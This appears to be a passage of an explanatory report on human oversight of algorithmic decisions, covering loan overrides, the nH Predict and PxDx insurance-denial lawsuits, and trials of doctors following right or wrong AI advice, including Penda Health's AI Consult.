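Staff may choose their overrides better if they can see the model's reasons. For *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu ran a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators saw the factors behind a recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that these evaluators did not disagree much more often but chose better cases, because they could spot factors that seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more who would default. The gains came from a small number of corrections to an already accurate algorithm, and evaluators who disagreed too often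 made decisions worse. In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*, 2025) found that evaluators did better with both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation.

An explanation may also discourage checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny tool showed only a number, so screeners had to consult the records. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records. Giving staff the original records along with the explanation is safer than letting the explanation replace them.

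People need feedback to learn when they are right to disagree with a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners made recommendations without later learning what happened to the families, whether or not an investigation followed. A screener could have made the same mistake for years without knowing. Loan officers can learn more, but only about the people they lend to.

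The Chinese lender began to use this partial feedback on 1 July 2024 by giving the default rate on an officer's past loans the same weight in evaluations as the number of loans approved. Afterwards, officers made better use of private information, and home-town ties harmed their decisions less. Complex applications and tiredness harmed their decisions more, perhaps because they were trying to weigh each case more carefully. The default rate still did not penalise an officer for refusing someone who would have repaid.

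A lender can obtain some of the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it lends €1,000 each to 100 of them and 30 repay nothing, it loses €30,000 but learns that the other 70 were sound customers. It can then check whether its model or its loan officers better predicted who would repay. A child-protection agency cannot ethically leave children in possible danger to see what happens. It could investigate a random sample of the reports it would otherwise close, but each visit would intrude on a family that staff saw no reason to disturb.

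## Insurance denials signed by doctors: nH Predict and PxDx

A health insurer can learn that a denial was wrong if the patient appeals, whereas a lender never learns whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. Most patients don't appeal, however, so an insurer can repeat a mistake for years without finding out. In two American lawsuits about such denials, patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need care, and Cigna over PxDx, a system that checks claims for payment. Both insurers say their doctors made the decisions, but the patients say software had already made them.

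### From a forecast to a denial

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It involves patients in skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation.

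The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that it also estimates how much the patient will recover, how intensive the therapy will be and what help the patient will need afterwards. The company describes the rest of the process as follows:

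1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
2. On each date the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator can extend the stay but cannot deny it.
3. If the coordinator does not extend the stay, the case goes to a medical director, who is a licensed physician.
4. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information, applies Medicare's criteria and decides.
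5. If Medicare cover is ending, the facility gives the patient a notice. The patient receives a detailed explanation only after appealing.

About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. On paper, the review process protects patients better than applicant-ranking software protects job applicants, because every proposed denial goes to a doctor, while a recruiter may never open a low-ranked application. The mistakes that no doctor sees are unnecessary extensions, which cost the insurer money but do not deprive a patient of care.

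However, the doctor has to decide whether the patient still meets Medicare's conditions for coverage, and the forecast only estimates the length of stay from what happened to similar patients. Medicare pays for a stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. Suppose a woman with a broken hip has a forecast of 17 days and lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. On day 17 the doctor has to judge whether she can manage at home, and the average stay of other people with broken hips is weak evidence about that. If some of those people left because their insurer stopped paying, their stays are also a poor guide to how much care patients need.

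UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that its medical directors do not rely on it when they deny cover. Even if that is true, the forecast can influence the outcome through the review date, because a patient can lose cover only when her case is reviewed. If the forecast leads a coordinator to schedule the review for day 17 instead of day 24, the patient has a week less to recover before a doctor assesses her. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using clinical judgement, so the forecast's influence depends on how free they are to ignore it.

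### A target of 1%

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no discretion, because 1% of a 16-day stay is less than four hours.

The target would have been very strict even as an average. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with an average forecast of 16 days, or 800 days in total. The target allows their actual stays to differ from the forecast by eight days in total. If one patient needs ten extra days, the coordinator misses the target unless another patient leaves early. The rules don't stop her from extending the stay, but she has a reason to refer another patient to the medical director sooner.

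Chance alone would also make most coordinators miss such a target. If the forecasts were exactly right on average and individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of five days, the average for 50 patients would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 days. The 1% target allows a difference of only 0.16 days. A coordinator who ignored the forecast and judged every case perfectly would meet it less than a fifth of the time, and would need more than 3,700 patients to meet it reliably. Staff with ordinary caseloads could meet the target consistently only by adjusting patients' stays to fit the forecast.

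The target would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays close to the forecast date to meet it, the forecasts will match the records, and any test of the tool based on those records will partly measure the target's effect.

Insurers have a legitimate reason to compare stays with a forecast. Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending, as UnitedHealth points out, and some facilities may keep patients longer than necessary. But an insurer could look for these facilities by comparing averages over thousands of patients, then examine the files where the difference is large. It would not need to discipline a coordinator over a difference of a few days. As with the targets for debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the problem is that staff may be penalised for using the judgement that their job formally requires.

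The medical director is supposed to catch premature referrals. How well that works depends partly on whether the doctors had similar targets, which the published accounts do not show.

### What the Lokken lawsuit can decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

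In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two claims to proceed, both based on the contract between UnitedHealth and its members. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. To determine whether it kept that promise, the court will have to decide who, or what, decided to stop paying, not whether Lokken needed a twentieth day in the facility.

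The promise is less precise than it sounds, because a nurse who coordinates care is arguably clinical staff. UnitedHealth could argue that it kept the promise even if a coordinator had followed the forecast closely. The plaintiffs would answer that someone who only passes on a forecast has not made a decision.

The plaintiffs' main theory of damages does not require them to show that each denial was wrong. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for. The applicants suing Workday similarly argue that unequal competition is itself the injury. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that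 the request came more than a year too late.

The most useful evidence about human oversight may come from a ruling on 9 March 2026. In U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors
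- the savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. This will make it harder to check whether the forecasts are accurate, but it matters less for the contract claims, because the same code could support a doctor's decision at one company and replace it at another. Pay and disciplinary records are better evidence of which happened, since they would show what staff risked by disagreeing with the tool.

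Her order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' case but does not isolate the tool's effect, since naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. A comparison with inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals might help, because UnitedHealth says naviHealth reviews stays there too, but without nH Predict. If denials rose just as much in those places, the cause was probably something other than nH Predict. But Elkins ruled that documents about those facilities were irrelevant because naviHealth did not use the tool there.

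She expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on that yet. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### What appeals reveal about errors

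The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that they won about 90% of their appeals. If UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure would not measure errors among the other 99,800 denials, though social media posts about the lawsuit often cite it as nH Predict's error rate.

People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have the strongest cases or the most determined families. If most patients who accepted a denial were well enough to go home, the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be close to 90% if people did not appeal because they were too ill, did not know how, or could not tell from the notice what to dispute.

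The figure is also not the tool's error rate. nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so its error would be the difference between that number and the time a patient needed. The appeals concern denials, which UnitedHealth says its doctors decided. They also leave out every patient whose stay a coordinator extended, so they cannot show how often the forecasts were wrong overall.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has better data on appeals, although they concern a different decision. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

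The table compares these results with the complaint's figures and with HEALTH CARE un-covered's figures for all Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval in 2023. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned | Share never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |
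| All advance approvals, 2023 | about 12% | more than 80% | about 10% | about 88% |
| nH Predict denials, as alleged | about 0.2% | about 90% | about 0.2% | about 99.8% |

For nursing-facility admissions, then, insurers reversed at least 17% of their denials. If patients had appealed every denial, and the untested ones had proved as weak as the rest, insurers would have reversed about 95%. The share that would have been reversed on appeal lies between these figures, but cannot be determined from the data. Even the lower figure, about one denial in six, is a problem for patients.

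An appeal can succeed even if the first reviewer was careful. The hospital may send better records, the patient may have become worse, or the insurer may give way because arguing would cost more than paying. Still, a 95% success rate is hard to explain if the first reviewers usually applied the right criteria to complete files. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care.

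The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials. This figure is poor evidence against nH Predict, though critics cite it, because the study covered admission and the tool forecasts length of stay. UnitedHealth also says that its coordinators stopped using the tool in admission reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG examined.

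The 97% figure is more informative about the doctors' review. If UnitedHealth's account is right, a medical director approved each of naviHealth's medical-necessity denials without relying on nH Predict. Yet nearly all of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. A doctor's signature therefore did not guarantee that a denial would survive appeal, whether or not an AI forecast was used. The inspector general asked whether insurers were giving contractors enough training and oversight.

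Two other results suggest that the outcome depended on more than the patient's condition. Denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Insurers and their contractors also refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between patients, and HHS OIG recommended that the Medicare agency find out whether they do. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

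An insurer could get much better evidence without waiting for appeals by paying independent doctors to review a random sample of 500 unappealed denials. The doctors would judge the original files without seeing the forecast or the first decision. If they would have approved 100, the insurer would know that about 20% of its unappealed denials were doubtful. Unlike the lender that has to make risky loans to test its refusals, the insurer would not need to change any decisions before running this test, though it should then correct those 100 denials.

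### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is simpler than nH Predict and makes no forecasts. When a clinic bills Cigna for a test, it sends one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts that combination. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says it designed the process to approve covered services faster and to send claims that do not meet the policy to a medical director for "review and sign-off".

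Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", although it admits using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. A fixed comparison of codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it need not involve AI. Whether it does makes little difference to the doctor's review, because a doctor can approve the result of a simple rule as carelessly as that of a complex model.

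The controversy began in March 2023 with an article by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Its main finding, based on documents, was that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That comes to about 100 hours of review. At one minute per claim, it would have taken 5,000 hours. ProPublica also reported that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At 1.2 seconds each, this would take 20 hours.

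Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors could consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Nobody could read all of that in 1.2 seconds, but the figure is an average and does not show how a doctor divided the time. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 claims would take 20 minutes, in which a doctor could open 20 files for a minute each and then approve all the denials. This would be a spot check of the rule, and a sensible one if all the claims had the same codes. The plaintiffs allege that doctors did not open patients' files at all.

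Cigna has a reasonable argument for treating similar claims together, but it fails for patients whose codes omit relevant facts. If Cigna's policy correctly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, 1,000 separate reviews would mostly lead to the same decision and delay payment of other claims. Cigna also points out that ProPublica's own article described PxDx as a cheap way of finding claims that the insurer was entitled to refuse. But a clinic might enter a routine diagnosis for a woman whose family history puts her at high risk of cancer. The codes would not match the policy, but her records might justify the test. A doctor who sees only the codes has almost no chance of detecting that mistake, and signing denials in batches leaves no opportunity to check individual claims.

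Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed that the service was necessary. This relies on patients to challenge wrongful denials, and many will not bother to appeal over a cheap test. Even a rule that often makes mistakes may therefore produce few appeals.

### The ruling on pushing the button

Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Many of their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because it was doctors who used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument on 31 March 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found Cigna's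 reading of the plan inconsistent with its plain language, even under the legal standard most lenient to Cigna.

Drozd also considered California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. This reasoning comes close to distinguishing human confirmation from human oversight. But he had to assume at this stage of the case that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

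However, Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the services. Like the Lokken case, the lawsuit is now mainly about who made the decisions. Drozd also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter, and these three had not received one. Patients, like Workday's applicants, can be unsure whether software played any part in their rejection.

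On 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They argue that Cigna applied one process to everybody. Cigna has said that the claims are too different to try together, because each service has its own coverage policy and the reasons for denial vary. Its objection will be stronger the more evidence it can produce that doctors considered these differences, but the claims will look much more alike if the records show doctors approving thousands of denials at once. Under the timetable in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March.

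### What a law requiring a clinician's decision demands

The California provision that Drozd applied requires the person who denies care to be licensed and competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request. A dermatologist who signs denials of heart surgery might fail that test however long she spends on each file. But the provision does not list what a competent doctor must read, so an insurer could argue that a doctor who saw only two billing codes had complied. Drozd's reasoning suggests that the doctor must at least have enough time to oversee the software's result.

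A state law of this kind is unlikely to settle the dispute over nH Predict, because the federal Medicare Act overrides many claims under state law, as it did most of those in the Lokken case. Requiring a competent clinician to decide also does not remove a target that an insurer uses to punish staff for departing from a forecast. To show that a doctor's judgement was independent, an insurer would need records of which documents the doctor opened, how long the review took, and how the company treated doctors who often disagreed with the software.

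## Doctors given right and wrong treatment advice

Researchers can test doctors' review by giving them advice known to be wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written descriptions of patients, so a wrong answer harms no one. This is a more direct test than a court has, because a court deciding whether an insurer's doctors really reviewed a denial must rely on letters, time records and testimony.

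### Planted errors and doctors trained to look for them

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

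Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three vignettes with correct advice, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the three with wrong advice. Some may have avoided the errors because they never saw the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

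The course therefore did not stop doctors from following bad advice that they were free to ignore. It may still have helped, but the trial had no comparison group of doctors who had not taken it. Every group used AI, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. It also tested diagnosis rather than treatment, although a wrong diagnosis will often lead to the wrong treatment.

A warning about the specific case may help doctors in a way that general training does not. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six vignettes with advice from a newer model, which again contained errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers based this rating on the average of ratings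 from three models of other families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. Other models may also detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

A hospital could instead hide the recommendations most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the harm from automation bias but produced more false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has.

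### Choosing an antidepressant

An older experiment comes closest to a real treatment recommendation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in vignettes. Doctors often find the right antidepressant by trial and error, and a third of patients still have symptoms after trying up to four. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones.

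Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with it. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, two right ones for every wrong one. They told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that nobody would judge any one model's reliability. The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice. Right advice raised it to 0.384, a difference that could easily be chance, while wrong advice lowered it significantly, to 0.299. The clinicians were about equally confident with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. They rated the wrong advice as only slightly less helpful than the right advice (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5).

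The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and some had a placebo sentence saying the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
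|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations significantly improved clinicians' use of right advice. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the list of facts, which was the only explanation that left their score significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. Such a list can mislead because every fact on it may be true even if the recommendation does not follow from them. One vignette described a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom the antidepressant venlafaxine is a poor choice. A clinician who sees four accurate details beside "venlafaxine" may feel that the model has taken the patient's history into account.

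*From model failure to system harm* cites a similar result in image-based diagnosis. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the images did not significantly reduce that loss.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations seem like a better safeguard, because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, many about diagnosis or treatment. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers.

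The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, they corrected 110 and changed 23 from right to wrong. The citations influenced both kinds of change. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed supportive, and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

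The last two figures rest on few cases, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have read the citations more generously. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Hiding the citations would also be a mistake, because they helped show when CORA was likely to be right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. A doctor who trusts a well-supported answer will usually be right, which makes the occasional wrong answer hard to catch.

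### Evidence from patients that contradicts the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, tested whether doctors notice when patients' results contradict an AI system's advice. The system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. In the first experiment, in which the drug worked, most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of the system's reliability made no detectable difference. According to the OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), the study involved more than 200 physicians in Spain, who often trusted the system even when data on patients' recovery contradicted it.

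Acting on the wrong classification may have made it look correct. If a drug works equally well for everyone and doctors give it more often to one group, more people in that group will recover. A doctor who does not compare treated and untreated patients within each group could take this as proof that the system was right.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check decisions that its clinicians have already entered in the patient's record. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. They see a wide range of illnesses, often without a senior colleague to consult. The first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback.

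The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. When a clinician types her notes, test orders, diagnosis or prescription and leaves that part of the form, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the record so far. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell means it found a moderate concern, and she can open the bell or ignore it. She has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can leave her plan unchanged.

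Penda first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts, because clinicians who see too many begin to ignore them, but made sure missing vital signs would trigger a red alert.

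Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians access to the tool, AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by the published figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

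Better notes may explain part of the improvement, because the physicians who rated the visits could judge only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call, and their answers may be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given what they wanted. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with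 the tool and 13.0 without it.

### How clinicians' response to alerts changed

AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which Penda called the "left in red" rate. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among the others.

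Clinicians with the tool also began to receive fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% for them, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The clinicians may have learned to practise better medicine, to write notes that avoided red alerts, or both.

The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, so it has the same weakness as the agreement rates discussed earlier. It was still informative, because the physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green tick. But a clinician who took the green tick as a second opinion would have missed the errors in that 34%. The target could also penalise sound judgement. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections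 in red even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Giving the injection anyway would have made that clinician's rate worse.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know who had used the tool, which limits the scope for bias, but a trial more independent of the developer carries more weight.

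*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports such a trial. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

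Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the likely range included no effect, running from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. As in the first study, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. AI Consult probably improves what clinicians write and plan, but neither study shows that patients recover more often.

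### Advice before judgement, or a check after it

Doctors who read a recommendation first may anchor on it, as the pathologists did on the AI's estimates of tumour cells. A Penda clinician starts from her own plan, unlike an insurer's medical director, who reviews a denial that colleagues have in effect proposed. If the tool misses a mistake in the clinician's plan, the plan is no worse than without AI, unless the green tick stops her from rechecking it. A false alarm does harm only if it persuades her to abandon a sound plan. Dangerous false alarms seem uncommon, since the expert panel in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues judged only 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

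Recording a doctor's plan before the check also shows what the AI changed. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 corrections and 23 new mistakes because the doctors had already recorded their answers. If the doctors had seen CORA's answer first, nobody could have told which final answers it had influenced.

But even after committing to the right answer, doctors in the same study gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 420 primary care physicians to assess a patient with psychiatric symptoms and then showed them an AI recommendation. The physicians were more likely to change their decision when the AI disagreed with them, especially if it recommended treatment. If this happens in practice, wrong advice will lead to unnecessary treatment more often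 than it leaves patients without treatment they need.

The order may also matter less for accuracy than one would expect from the argument about anchoring. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether doctors used it for a first or second opinion. No trial has compared Penda's arrangement with having the same tool propose a treatment at the start of the visit.

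The two arrangements also suit different aims. Advice at the start can save work, which is often why an organisation buys the system, whereas a check at the end adds work because the clinician must still make the whole decision and then respond to the alerts. Penda's tool partly combines the two, since an alert about a patient's history arrives before the clinician has chosen a diagnosis and can influence that choice.

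### The harm in rejecting good advice

Doctors also harm patients when they reject good advice, though concern about automation bias can make every override look like good judgement. Rejecting good advice was the larger problem in the study by Chanda and colleagues. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the doctor did not correct the mistake. In 17 cases a doctor gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.

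Clinicians at Penda also left much good advice unused. The expert panel considered 92% of the 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% in part. The panel judged their response unjustified in 72% of cases, though the experts saw the AI's advice, which may have influenced them. Clinicians may have had more reason to respond in the earlier study, where managers coached them and compared their rates, than in the trial, which added no incentives.

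During the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were not yet reliably visible.

Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment wasted much of the good advice they were given. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians who saw the recommendations averaged 0.356. The researchers chose the 0.667, so it doesn't measure how well a real model chooses antidepressants. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and chose slightly worse drugs. A course that only makes doctors more sceptical of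 AI could therefore do harm.

Trials with real models had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium*, the doctors' diagnostic reasoning did not improve significantly, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial by Goh's group tested decisions after diagnosis, such as when to stop blood thinners before surgery. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision making but don't replace it*, the trial compared 46 doctors with a chatbot, 46 without one, and the chatbot alone. The doctors with the chatbot scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues also found no clear advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone.

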